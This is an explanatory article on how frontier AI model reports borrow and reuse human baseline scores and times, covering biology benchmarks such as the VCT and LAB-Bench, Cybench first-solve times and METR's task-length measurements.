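# Borrowed and reused human baselines in frontier AI model reports

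## What human baselines do in frontier model reports

A model report is the document that an AI developer publishes with a new model to describe how it tested the model and what risks it found. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the GPT and Claude models, call these documents "system cards", while other companies prefer "model card". Google DeepMind also publishes separate documents on severe risks, such as the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), Anthropic distinguishes system cards, which it publishes with each model, from risk reports, which cover all its models at once and follow their own schedule.

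Much of a model report consists of benchmark results. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and its score means little on its own. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a proposed standard for such reports, gives the example of a model that scores 60%. Nobody can tell from that number how much real-world risk the model poses, because the questions might be easy for any student or too hard for most professors.

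A human baseline is the score or time that people achieved on a test, used as a reference point for a model's result. For example, GPQA is a set of science questions written by PhD experts. When OpenAI introduced a newer science benchmark, it noted that GPT-4 had scored 39% on GPQA in 2023 and that GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. Without a baseline, these scores show only that models improved, but comparing them with the expert baseline of 70% shows that models went from well below the experts to well above them.

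Developers also use older models, instead of humans, as the reference point. McCaslin and colleagues warn that if each model is only a little better than the last, this comparison never looks alarming, however capable the whole series has become. A human baseline is less prone to this problem because human performance changes much less.

With a human baseline, a developer can turn a percentage score into a claim about how a model compares with people. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes biology capabilities that "significantly exceed human expert baselines". *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, states that the model beat a human efficiency baseline on 96% of the levels of ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, "effectively reaching human parity".

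Developers also use these human scores in decisions about safeguards, so a single score can matter a great deal. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" at or near expert scores. Anthropic treats a result as noteworthy when it reaches what the company calls a benchmark of notable capability, which it sometimes sets at the human baseline. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, explain that if a model does worse than experts on a test of dangerous knowledge, a developer has a natural reason to rule the danger out.

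### Where the human number comes from

Sometimes the developer collects the human baseline itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a baseline from 19 PhD scientists with laboratory experience who had answered the company's version of ProtocolQA, a set of 108 questions about faulty laboratory procedures. Twelve other PhD experts had answered TroubleshootingBench, a similar test built from unpublished procedures. A developer that runs its own baseline can give people and the model exactly the same questions, but it also has a commercial interest in the result.

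A third-party baseline is one that a group other than the developer measured. OpenAI's card also includes one for the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions. The nonprofit SecureBio reported that 36 experts averaged 22.1% on it. An outside group has less reason to want a particular result, but it has no control over which version of the test a developer later runs, or how.

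A reused baseline is one that a developer carries over from a report on an earlier model, or from an earlier version of the test. One example is the 19 scientists' score of 54%, which already appears in OpenAI's April 2025 system card for its o3 and o4-mini models. OpenAI called it the "consensus" baseline then, and put the experts' median at 42%. In 2026 it called the 54% "80th-percentile expert performance". These are different statistics, because a consensus score normally marks the answer most of the experts gave, while an 80th-percentile score belongs to an individual who did better than about four-fifths of the others. The two could coincide, but OpenAI did not explain the new name in its 2026 description of the test.

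A baseline can be both reused and "third-party", since the first term refers to its age and the second to its origin. For example, Anthropic's threshold for notable capability on the VCT is the expert average of 0.221, which comes from SecureBio's study, and the Mythos 5.1 card refers readers to "prior system cards" for a detailed description of the test.

Some numbers look like human baselines although nobody sat the test to produce them. The o3 card divides its security puzzles into high-school, collegiate and professional levels, and gives o3's success rate on the professional ones as 59%. These levels reflect an in-house expert's judgment of the skill each puzzle needed, so the 59% is not a comparison with professionals, though it could easily be read as one. Expert judgment is a reasonable substitute when measurement is impractical, and McCaslin and colleagues accept it as long as the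 developer describes how it gathered the opinions. OpenAI does some of this in the Astra card, where it sets a threshold of 0.60 for one protein-prediction test, describes it as preliminary, and attributes it to internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. If a summary table leaves out that explanation, readers can't tell that the 0.60 is a judgment while the 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench is a score people actually achieved.

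### The facts a reader needs

Provenance is the traceable record of who made a baseline, with which people, on which questions and under which conditions. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for presenting AI test results, uses the word more narrowly, to mean whether the developer, an outside party or both together reported a model's score. A human score needs a longer record because people vary far more than copies of a model do, and their results depend on how long they had and how hard they tried.

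*How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives an unusually full account of a human baseline. It describes a competition that Epoch AI held at MIT to find the baseline for FrontierMath, a benchmark of 300 difficult mathematics problems.

| Fact | Why it matters | Epoch AI's competition |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | Small groups give noisy scores | About 40, in eight teams |
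| Qualifications | "Expert" can mean a student or a leading specialist | Exceptional undergraduates and subject experts, roughly half and half in most teams |
| Recruitment | One city or laboratory may not represent a field | Mostly Boston mathematicians, with few specialists in analysis |
| Questions answered | A subset may be harder or easier than the full test | 23 problems, some of them chosen to suit the participants |
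| Answer format | Some formats reward guessing | Credit for a correct answer to the problem |
| Time | Short sittings hold people back | 4.5 hours |
| Tools | Searching and coding raise scores | Internet and code, but no generative AI and no outside help |
| Incentives | People without a reason to try may not | Prizes of $1,000, $800 and $400, and $150 for other participants |
| Summary statistic | Mean, median and best score can lie far apart | 19% for the average team, 35% for all teams combined |
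| Uncertainty | A small gap may be chance | Most teams between 13% and 26% |
| Date | Tests and models both change | 2025, against the leading system of the time |

That leading system, OpenAI's o4-mini-medium, solved 22% of the competition problems, more than the average team's 19% but less than the 35% solved by the teams combined. Epoch AI considered 19% too low a human baseline because no team had specialists in all four of the advanced subjects. It considered 35% too high because that figure counts a problem as solved if any of the eight teams solved it, which is similar to giving humans eight attempts and the model one. It estimated the human baseline for those problems at between 20% and 30%.

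Extending the result to the whole benchmark was harder still. Research-level problems made up 70% of the competition but only 40% of FrontierMath. When Epoch AI reweighted the human scores to allow for this, they rose to about 30% and 52%. But the same correction implied that o4-mini-medium would score about 37% on the full benchmark, and it actually scored 19%. Even though Epoch AI had designed the competition and had all the data, it could not confidently extend its baseline from 23 problems to 300, and a developer who borrows a human score from a published paper has much less information to work with.

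An invented example shows how few facts it takes to overturn a verdict. A report puts a model at 50% and experts at 40%, and concludes that the model is above expert level. Suppose that the 40% is a mean, and that the experts had five minutes per question. The evaluators could have allowed thirty minutes, or used the 80th-percentile expert as the reference point, with these results:

| | Mean expert | 80th-percentile expert |
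|---|---|---|
| Five minutes per question | 40% | 48% |
| Thirty minutes per question | 47% | 56% |

With the same answers, the model stays ahead if only one of the two facts changes, but falls six points behind if both do.

The number of experts also matters. If individual scores in the original sitting have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the mean for ten experts is 15/√10, or about 4.7 points. The 95% confidence interval then runs from roughly 29% to 51%, which includes the model's 50%. With forty experts, the interval shrinks to about 35% to 45%, and the model's lead looks real. High percentiles are less stable than means. Among twelve people, as in the TroubleshootingBench baseline, the 80th percentile is close to the third-best score, so one person's poor performance could shift the threshold.

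### Errors in two directions

A human baseline that is too low makes a model look more capable and more dangerous than it is. According to McCaslin and colleagues, this usually happens when evaluators recruit suitable people but allow them too little time, withhold tools they would normally use or give them no reason to make an effort. The model then beats a score that competent people would have exceeded under better conditions. As a result, safety teams take precautions that the model may not need, and everyone else overestimates what AI can do.

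When a baseline is too high, a report can show a model falling short even though it has passed the level that matters. This is the worse error for safety, at least where a developer treats a score below the experts' as grounds for ruling out a danger. The choice of statistic can cause this error even when the measurements are correct. On a multiple-choice test of hands-on biological knowledge, the o3 card gives expert scores of 63% for the 80th-percentile PhD expert and 80% for the experts' consensus. Nearly all the models that OpenAI plotted beat the first figure, but none of the o3 and o4-mini models it tested beat the second. A reader who saw only the 80% figure would conclude that the new models had not reached expert level, while one who saw only the 63% figure would conclude that most of them had outscored four-fifths of the experts.

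When a human baseline is used for safety decisions, developers can defensibly err on the low side, because a low baseline triggers safeguards early. But published baselines are rarely used only for that purpose. Anyone can cite them as evidence that AI outperforms scientists, and a baseline set low out of caution is inaccurate for that comparison.

### Three faults that look alike

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines from AI evaluations and concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support claims of "super-human" performance. A baseline can have either problem without the other.

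A human baseline is weak when it comes from too few people, the wrong specialists, or people who had too little time. Publishing these details does not fix the baseline, but it lets readers give it less weight. Epoch AI's 19% is somewhat weak in this sense, and readers can see why because the group explained which experts its teams lacked.

Readers can't judge the quality of an undocumented baseline, even if it is excellent. OpenAI's description of the TroubleshootingBench baseline gives the number of experts, their PhDs and the 80th-percentile score, but not how long they had, what they could look up or whether they were paid. Publishing the missing facts, or tracing them to an earlier document, would fix this. Testing more experts is necessary only if those facts reveal a problem with the baseline. A report with no human comparison leaves a bigger gap. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of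 academic papers on AI capabilities, treats a capability claim as not fully interpretable when readers would expect a human baseline and the paper has none.

The last fault is the hardest to spot because the baseline itself is sound. Researchers measured the right people carefully and documented their work, but a report then compared those people's score with a model result from different conditions. Reed and colleagues did this in their own paper when they took a chart of test results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and added human expert scores to make it easier to interpret. On the virology questions, the experts had answered in a multiple-response format, where they had to mark every correct statement and no incorrect one. Gemini had taken an easier single-select version, where it had to pick the one correct option. Reed and colleagues disclosed the mismatch in a note under the chart, but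 anyone who copies the bars without the note will overstate the model's lead.

More documentation of the experts would not help there. Either the model has to take the test in the same format as the people, or the report has to drop the comparison. Anthropic dropped it for part of a test on designing RNA sequences, which Dyno Therapeutics had given to 57 people. In the main version, the people had two to three hours, the models had a two-hour budget for using their tools, and Dyno graded both against the same rubric. In a second version, the models also received eight earlier attempts with their scores and had 24 hours to improve on them. The people had not had that help, so Anthropic left their scores off the chart.

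## How outside groups measured experts on biology tests, 2024 to 2025

In June 2025, Epoch AI published *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review of how eight AI companies test their models for biological risk. It found that three publicly described benchmarks appeared most often: SecureBio's VCT, parts of FutureHouse's LAB-Bench, and parts of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. All three had human scores from outside the AI companies. The people who took the tests worked under quite different rules, which a chart of their scores doesn't show.

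### LAB-Bench and the questions people skipped

FutureHouse, a research organization that wants to automate scientific work, released the Language Agent Biology Benchmark (LAB-Bench) in July 2024, with 2,457 multiple-choice questions in eight categories. In *LAB-Bench*, Rodriques (2024) presented it as a test of research tasks rather than knowledge. Four of the categories appear in the AI companies' reports. ProtocolQA, which OpenAI later adapted, contains questions about faulty laboratory procedures. SeqQA covers reading and manipulating DNA and protein sequences, and FigQA covers interpreting figures from papers. Cloning Scenarios are multi-step problems about experiments that cut and join pieces of DNA. Rodriques expected a trained molecular biologist to need at least 10 minutes for each problem in this last category.

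FutureHouse used PhD-level scientists for its human baseline and let them use any tools they had, except AI chat tools. The models had no tools. In July 2024, every model FutureHouse tested trailed the humans in every category, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet narrowly beat them on one measure of reading tables. On SeqQA, where DNA software helps a great deal, FutureHouse was comparing biologists who had software with models that did not. Rodriques acknowledged this and predicted that models with the right tools might catch up in some categories. FigQA and ProtocolQA don't require tools, so the gap there was harder to attribute to tool access.

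Being allowed to search the internet may have helped people on ProtocolQA in a way that FutureHouse did not intend. The questions are based on public protocols, and Ho and Berg point out that anyone with internet access can look up the correct version. The rules Rodriques describes did not forbid this, so part of the human score could reflect skill at searching rather than troubleshooting. Nothing in the announcement shows how often people tried to look up the protocols.

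AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary published the week the VCT came out, gives a human average of 79% on ProtocolQA and an expert average of 38% on BioLP-bench, another test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols. The BioLP-bench "experts" were graduate students, so the 41-point gap reflects differences in the seniority of the people as well as the difficulty of the questions.

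The 79% also applies only to the multiple-choice version. OpenAI's 19 scientists, who had to supply their own answers, had a median score of 42%. They were not the same people who scored 79%, so the format may not explain the whole difference. Still, a developer that ran the open-ended version and cited 79% would have set the human baseline far too high.

The Cloning Scenarios baseline is the weakest in LAB-Bench. The questions took so much work that the evaluators often decided they were not worth answering. Rodriques warned that the resulting score might be "unreasonably low" for trained molecular biologists, and suggested that human baselines may stop being meaningful for the hardest tests because few people will put in the effort.

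How much the skipping matters depends on the statistic. LAB-Bench lets test-takers choose "insufficient information" instead of an answer, and Inspect Evals' *LAB-Bench*, a guide to running the public questions, defines three measures. Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by all questions. Precision is the number of correct answers divided by the questions that the test-taker actually attempted, and coverage is the share attempted. It follows that

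accuracy = precision × coverage.

Suppose a biologist attempts 10 of 33 Cloning Scenarios and gets 8 right. Precision is 80%, coverage is 30% and accuracy is 24%, so the same biologist looks highly competent on precision and very weak on accuracy. Precision also flatters people who attempt only the questions they find easy. Rodriques saw this with models in 2024, when some scored above chance on precision by skipping hard scenarios and guessing at easier ones. Anyone who borrows "the human score" on Cloning Scenarios needs to know which measure it is and how FutureHouse counted skipped questions, but the announcement includes neither detail.

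*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), by FutureHouse researchers and colleagues, described a harder successor to LAB-Bench. It noted that models had come to surpass human level on the original Cloning Scenarios, and immediately repeated the caveat about the human evaluation. The "baseline results" it reports for the new benchmark are scores of AI models rather than people. Models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on the new benchmark than on the matching parts of LAB-Bench, so the 2024 human scores cannot simply be applied to the new version.

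There is a smaller mismatch within the original test. FutureHouse published only 80% of the questions and kept the rest private to check whether models had trained on the public ones. Inspect Evals counts 108 public questions for ProtocolQA, 600 for SeqQA, 181 for FigQA and 33 for Cloning Scenarios, down from 41. If the human evaluators worked on the full set, a developer that runs only the public questions is comparing its model with people who took a slightly different test. This probably makes little difference for SeqQA, but each Cloning Scenarios question is worth about three percentage points.

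Rodriques does not report how many people took part, what share of each category they answered, how long they had or what FutureHouse paid them. The announcement also omits their scores on SeqQA, FigQA and Cloning Scenarios, noting only that humans do well on FigQA. Their pay would be especially useful to know, because the reason to distrust the Cloning Scenarios baseline is that the evaluators were reluctant to spend time on it.

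### The virologists behind 22.1%

The VCT came out in April 2025. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the nonprofit recruited virologists, some of them at the annual meeting of the American Society for Virology, to write questions about problems from their own laboratory work. Each writer needed at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was almost six years. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them. SecureBio then removed those that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Of more than 500 submissions, 322 remained, and 221 of those included an image.

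The human baseline comes from 36 experts, a number given in OpenAI's Astra card but missing from SecureBio's article. SecureBio credits 68 experts with the submissions, and AI Frontiers mentions 57 virologists who helped develop the test, but both numbers count people who made the questions rather than those who took the test for the baseline. The two groups may have overlapped, because AI Frontiers specifies that the experts received questions they had not written or reviewed, a precaution needed only if some of them had also worked on the test.

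The fullest account of the conditions came ten months later in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which used the VCT and several related tests to study whether AI helps people without biology training. The team included SecureBio researchers, so they were well placed to know how the expert baselines were produced. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except large language models and colleagues. The paper gives this range for several tests together, so the time allowed for a VCT question is unclear. It reports an expert VCT score of 22.2%, which is 0.1 percentage points above SecureBio's figure.

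All the experts answered multiple-response questions, which had four to ten statements each and gave no credit for partly correct answers. Someone who judged each statement by coin toss would, on average, get a four-statement question right once in 16 attempts and a ten-statement question right once in 1,024. Guessing on a single-select question with four options would be right once in four attempts.

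The format is also why 22.1% is a less embarrassing score than it sounds. If a virologist judges each statement correctly 80% of the time, and the judgments are independent, the chance of getting a whole question right is 0.8 to the power of the number of statements:

| Statements in the question | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|
| 4 | 41% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 10 | 11% |

An expert who is right about four statements in five could easily score near the published average. This estimate makes the crude assumption that errors are independent, when one misunderstanding of an experiment will often lead an expert to get several statements wrong, but it still shows how severe the scoring is.

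Zhang and colleagues gave VCT questions to ten people without virology training, whose backgrounds were in fields such as English, film and psychology. With the internet but no AI, and up to an hour and a half per question, they averaged 5.1%, compared with the virologists' 22.1%. The test evidently measures knowledge that virologists have and that ordinary searching does not provide.

When the same novices could also use AI models, mostly from the first half of 2025, their average rose to 27.7%, higher than the experts'. But they had at least three times as long per question. The experts had an advantage too, because SecureBio had picked their questions to suit them, while the novices were equally unprepared for all of the virology. These differences make it hard to say what the gap would have been under the same rules.

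Part of the experts' low score may come from the answer key. Each correct answer is the agreed view of a few virologists, and SecureBio concluded that individual experts were worse than it had expected at identifying that view. The 22.1% is thus an estimate of how often one virologist, working alone for up to half an hour, matches it. An expert can lose a point by not knowing the answer or by holding a reasonable opinion that the reviewers did not share. Ho and Berg likewise describe the problems as close to the limits of what experts agree on. SecureBio also noticed some questions where AI models consistently disagreed with the key, and began to wonder how to measure progress once expert knowledge is no longer a reliable standard.

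### What matching questions to specialties does

SecureBio asked each virologist which areas they knew best and gave them a subset of the test's questions from those areas. These expertise-matched questions raise the experts' scores because virology is too broad for anyone to have hands-on experience of all of it. A person who has spent six years growing one family of viruses in cell culture will know why a culture failed, but may never have used the methods covered in other questions.

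A hypothetical test illustrates the size of the effect. It has 100 questions, 25 from each of four specialties. Four experts, one per specialty, each answer 40% of the questions in their own specialty correctly and 12% of the others.

| | Questions | Correct answers per expert | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own specialty | 25 | 10 | 40% |
| The other three specialties | 75 | 9 | 12% |
| Whole test | 100 | 19 | 19% |

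With matched questions, the "expert average" in this example is 40%, which is the score you'd expect if you sent every question to the right specialist. Any one expert would get 19% on the whole test. A model that scores 30% on every topic is therefore worse than the specialist on each topic but much better than any single expert overall.

There is a good argument for reporting the higher, matched score. A researcher with a failed experiment asks a colleague who knows the method, so the matched score is the right one for judging whether a model could stand in for that colleague. It also makes a claim that the model beats experts harder to dismiss, since the experts answered questions in their own specialties. The argument is weaker when a developer uses the score to rule out danger, because a model can score below the matched baseline while already covering more areas of virology than any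 living virologist. That breadth might be the most useful thing about the model for someone without access to a department of specialists.

The matched average also depends on how many experts come from each specialty. Suppose that one of the four specialties is harder, so that its specialists score only 20% on their own questions while the others still score 40%. With equal numbers from each specialty, the average is 35%. If seven of ten experts come from the hard specialty, the average falls to 26%, even though the questions and the experts' competence are unchanged. SecureBio's article does not break its experts down by specialty, so readers cannot tell from it whether the mix raised or lowered the 22.1% average.

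People usually quote SecureBio's comparison of average scores. It reported that OpenAI's o3, the leading model on the test in April 2025, scored 43.8% on the whole benchmark, while the experts averaged 22.1% on their subsets. SecureBio also made a more careful comparison, because those averages cover different mixes of questions. It compared the model with each expert on that expert's own questions and found that o3 did better than 94% of them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 37.6% on the whole test, ranked in the 81st percentile by the same method. This method doesn't disadvantage an expert who drew unusually hard questions, because the model faces the same ones.

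Even these rankings are rough. SecureBio's article does not give the number of questions per expert, and small subsets produce noisy scores. If someone with a true success rate of 22% answered 20 questions, the standard error would be about nine percentage points. Averaging over 36 people removes much of that noise from the 22.1% average, but a percentile rank depends on whether the model outscored each expert, and some of those results would change if the experts answered different questions.

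SecureBio later used the same design for newer tests, and at least one later model report mentions it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says in one sentence that the human reference score for a SecureBio test on human pathogens comes from expert-specific subsets of the questions, not the complete set. Without that sentence, most people would assume that the experts and the model had answered the same questions.

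### Human scores cited from RAND

The third set of human scores is the hardest to trace. In February 2025, Sunishchal Dev and colleagues at RAND, a nonprofit research institute, issued a working paper called *Toward Comprehensive Benchmarking of the Biological Knowledge of Frontier Large Language Models*. Other researchers soon began to use it as a source of human scores. Reed and colleagues list it as one of three sources for the expert scores they added to Google's chart. The other two are the VCT and LAB-Bench papers, so Reed and colleagues probably cited the RAND paper for the WMDP score.

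The captions in Ho and Berg's review support that reading. They list the working paper as a source for both the biology part of WMDP (1,273 questions) and the chemistry part (408 questions). The biology caption also lists two other sources and does not separate the human data from the model scores that each source supplied.

AI Frontiers gives the WMDP expert baseline as 60%, without attributing it to RAND or anyone else. It does not specify whether the figure covers biology, chemistry or both, and expert scores in the two subjects could differ widely. A biologist answering chemistry questions is in the same position as the experts in the invented example when they answer questions outside their specialty. The commentary compares the 60% with a score of about 87% for OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, and discloses that one of its authors had advised the makers of WMDP.

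Neither Reed and colleagues nor Ho and Berg explain who the WMDP experts were, how many took part, or how long they had, so a citation to the working paper doesn't give readers these details. They also don't make clear whether RAND tested the experts itself or took the numbers from another source. If RAND took them from another source, the working paper is not the original source, and a developer that cites RAND is using a secondhand number.

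WMDP is a poor test of the limits of current models. In June 2025, Ho and Berg already considered WMDP and LAB-Bench largely saturated, meaning that leading models scored too close to the top to be told apart. By August 2026, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) had found, in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, that many tasks in biology benchmarks no longer provided useful information and that recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks. Dev also worked on that study.

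### What a developer could have copied

Developers had access to more than a percentage. The table lists what they could find on the two better-described baselines and marks later additions.

| | LAB-Bench | VCT |
|---|---|---|
| People | PhD-level scientists | 36 virologists |
| Questions | Evaluators often skipped Cloning Scenarios | Subsets matched to each person's declared specialties |
| Format | Multiple choice, with an option to decline | Multiple-response, all or nothing |
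| Time | Not in FutureHouse's announcement | 15 to 30 minutes per question (published in 2026) |
| Tools | Anything except AI chat tools | Internet; the ban on language models and colleagues appeared in print in 2026 |
| Pay | Not in FutureHouse's announcement | Not in SecureBio's article |
| Human score | 79% on ProtocolQA | 22.1% on average |
| Stated weakness | Cloning Scenarios score may be too low | Individual experts often missed the consensus answer |

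FutureHouse's warnings had been public since July 2024, so any developer that compared a model with humans on Cloning Scenarios in 2025 could have added that the human evaluators had tools and skipped many of the questions. Reed and colleagues point out that OpenAI published its o3 report on April 16, 2025, before SecureBio had released its recommended method for the VCT. From late April onwards, a developer could have written that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on multiple-response questions from their own specialties. That wording is hardly longer than "the expert baseline is 22.1%", and it would have made clear that the number was not one person's score on the whole test. For WMDP, the most a developer could have done from these citations was to name the RAND working paper and specify which part of the test the human score came from.

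## Human times and scores for cyber and AI research tests, 2024 to 2026

Tests of hacking and AI research often consist of long single tasks, such as breaking into a deliberately vulnerable server or making a piece of code run faster. The human baseline for such a task is usually the time a person needs, rather than a percentage score as on a biology test. Evaluators have taken these times from competition records, from professionals they paid and timed, and from experts' estimates. Readers can't tell from a headline such as "the model completed an eight-hour task" which method produced the number.

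### The fastest team in a competition

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) contains 40 tasks from four "capture the flag" competitions, in which teams find and exploit weaknesses in software to retrieve a hidden string of text, the flag. Similar benchmarks had rated difficulty by the points that organizers assign to each challenge in advance, which are subjective. The Cybench researchers, at Stanford University, instead used first-solve time, which is how long the first team took to solve a task. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

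First-solve times have a big advantage over many human baselines because they come from people who were trying hard. The first team to solve a challenge earns extra points or a prize, plus some prestige. By contrast, the biologists in FutureHouse's study skipped many of the Cloning Scenarios because each one took so much work.

A first-solve time is the fastest team's time, which can be far below the typical team's and tends to fall as more teams enter. The HackTheBox competition, which supplied 17 of the tasks, had 4,493 teams, while HKCert, which supplied two, had just over 500. Suppose a challenge takes the median team ten hours, and solve times follow a lognormal distribution in which about two-thirds of teams need between 3.7 and 27 hours. If every team starts at once, the fastest of 500 will typically finish in about 30 minutes and the fastest of 4,500 in about 16 minutes.

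The times are also for whole teams, so they can understate the work involved. Four people who finish in 30 minutes may have put in two hours of work between them. The times can also overstate the work, because the clock starts when the organizers release the challenge, and the eventual winners may have been working on a different one. The time of almost 25 hours for one challenge may also include sleep.

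Some of the recorded times are estimates. HackTheBox did not publish first-solve times, so Zhang, Perry and colleagues used the shortest time among the eight teams that had solved every challenge. This method would miss a faster team that failed on another challenge. For one HKCert task, they found an announcement that four teams had solved it 4 hours and 52 minutes into the competition. The organizers had released a second wave of challenges at the four-hour mark and classed this one as easy, so the researchers assumed it belonged to the second wave and recorded 52 minutes. If it was available from the start, the correct figure is more than five times longer. They explain these estimates in an appendix, but they also use the 52-minute figure in their main results, as the time for the hardest task that GPT-4o solved with step-by-step guidance.

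Without guidance, no model in the 2024 study solved a task with a first-solve time above 11 minutes. The paper's own abstract describes the solved tasks as ones that "took human teams up to 11 minutes to solve", without mentioning that these were the fastest teams. Most teams would have needed longer, so anyone who reads 11 minutes as the time a normal professional needs will underestimate the models.

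Evaluators soon began using the human times to describe how capable a model was. The US and UK governments' AI safety institutes tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Cybench before the model's October 2024 release, and their agent solved a task with a first-solve time of 75 minutes. Zhang, Perry and colleagues at Stanford had reported 11 minutes for their own agent, using the same human times. They attribute much of the difference to the setup, since the institutes let the model take 100 steps and the Stanford agent had 15.

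Other evaluations report only a success rate. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) used a 39-challenge version of Cybench and averaged three runs. This kind of percentage has no matching human score, because Cybench gives a first-solve time for each task, not the share of tasks a typical team would solve. In one sense the human score is 100%, since at least one team solved each task. A developer who wants a human comparison has to give the first-solve times of the tasks its model solved and say which of the original 40 tasks was left out.

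### Timing paid professionals

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited AI researchers for RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks from 2024. One task is to speed up a small program for a graphics chip, and another is to train GPT-2, an old language model, to answer questions. According to *AIDE* (2025), a paper on an AI agent that METR tested on RE-Bench, the researchers came from companies such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and from universities including Stanford and MIT. They had eight hours per task and were told to get the best score they could.

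When a test has a fixed time limit, the human baseline is the score people reach by that limit, so whether the agent or the people score higher can depend on the limit chosen. In the RE-Bench results shown in *AIDE*, the agent outperformed the people within six hours because it could run many more experiments in that time, but the people eventually caught up. *AIDE* also reports that on the graphics-chip task the agent found a faster solution than any of nine human experts did "within 64 hours". Since each person had eight hours, the 64 hours is presumably a combined total, but nine full sessions would come to 72. The comparison is worth checking against METR's own records before quoting it.

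METR later used RE-Bench for a different kind of claim. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can complete, measured in human time. METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, which in its simplest form is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a human expert needs for a task, p(t) is the model's chance of completing it and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is h, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If all the human times are too long by some factor, h is too long by the same factor, so errors in the human baseline go straight into the headline number.

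RE-Bench didn't fit this scheme well, because its participants were told to score as high as possible, not to complete a task. METR treated six of the tasks as eight hours long, and counted a model as successful if it reached the mean score of the people who had worked for seven to nine hours. The eight hours is therefore a limit that METR chose, and some of the experts must have failed by this standard, since their scores were below the mean. The experts could also use AI tools, which METR acknowledged could have raised their scores, whereas the virologists who took the VCT could not use language models.

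Most of the other tasks came from HCAST, a larger METR collection, where people aimed for a set score and METR recorded how long they took. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes these people as skilled professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average and more among those who did the software tasks. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and, like the agents, had never seen the project before. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. A regular employee who knew the code would probably be faster, so a model that matches METR's contractors has not necessarily matched the people it might work alongside.

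METR's exclusion of failed attempts matters even more, because it makes hard tasks look shorter than they are for most professionals, and so makes the models' horizons look too short as well. In the 2025 paper, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and METR based its completion times on the successes alone. It takes the geometric mean of those times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average (for times of two and eight hours, it gives four hours instead of five). If five people try a task and only the two quickest finish, the task's official length is the geometric mean of those two times.

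ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tried to measure this effect. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The analysis could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which might bias the trend. Still, METR's data are better evidence that horizons are growing quickly than that a given model can do, say, exactly five hours of human work.

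The people's success rates could themselves be a baseline. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* estimates the task length up to which a model is more reliable than the people METR tested. It finds that this length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's usual measure over the same period. METR has given its human success rates less prominence because people had poor incentives to persist with long tasks. That is a fair objection, since someone who gives up after six hours may still have been able to do the task. But the same problem also casts some doubt on the completion times for long tasks, because the people who finished may have been those who were making quick progress.

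The time a task takes people is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for an AI, even when that time is measured perfectly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for the models. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

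### Hours that nobody timed

Timing people on long tasks is expensive. Two attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work, and more if some people failed and METR had to replace them. Many of the longest "human times" are estimates instead.

In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number expected to take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for six of the 14 long tasks in the earlier set, but only five of the 31 in the new one. The share of long tasks with a measured human time therefore fell from 43% to 16%, as models were becoming good enough for those tasks to matter.

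Some of METR's estimates are experts' judgments. Others come from quality-assurance runs, in which someone checks that a task works but doesn't follow the rules of a timed attempt. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* explains that METR has also used the length of similar tasks that people had completed. These are reasonable ways to fill a gap, and a quality-assurance run at least involves a person doing the work, but all of these estimates are in the same column as the measured times. A March 2026 presentation by METR (2026) describes each task's length as either observed or estimated, and the standard analysis treats an estimate as if it were exact.

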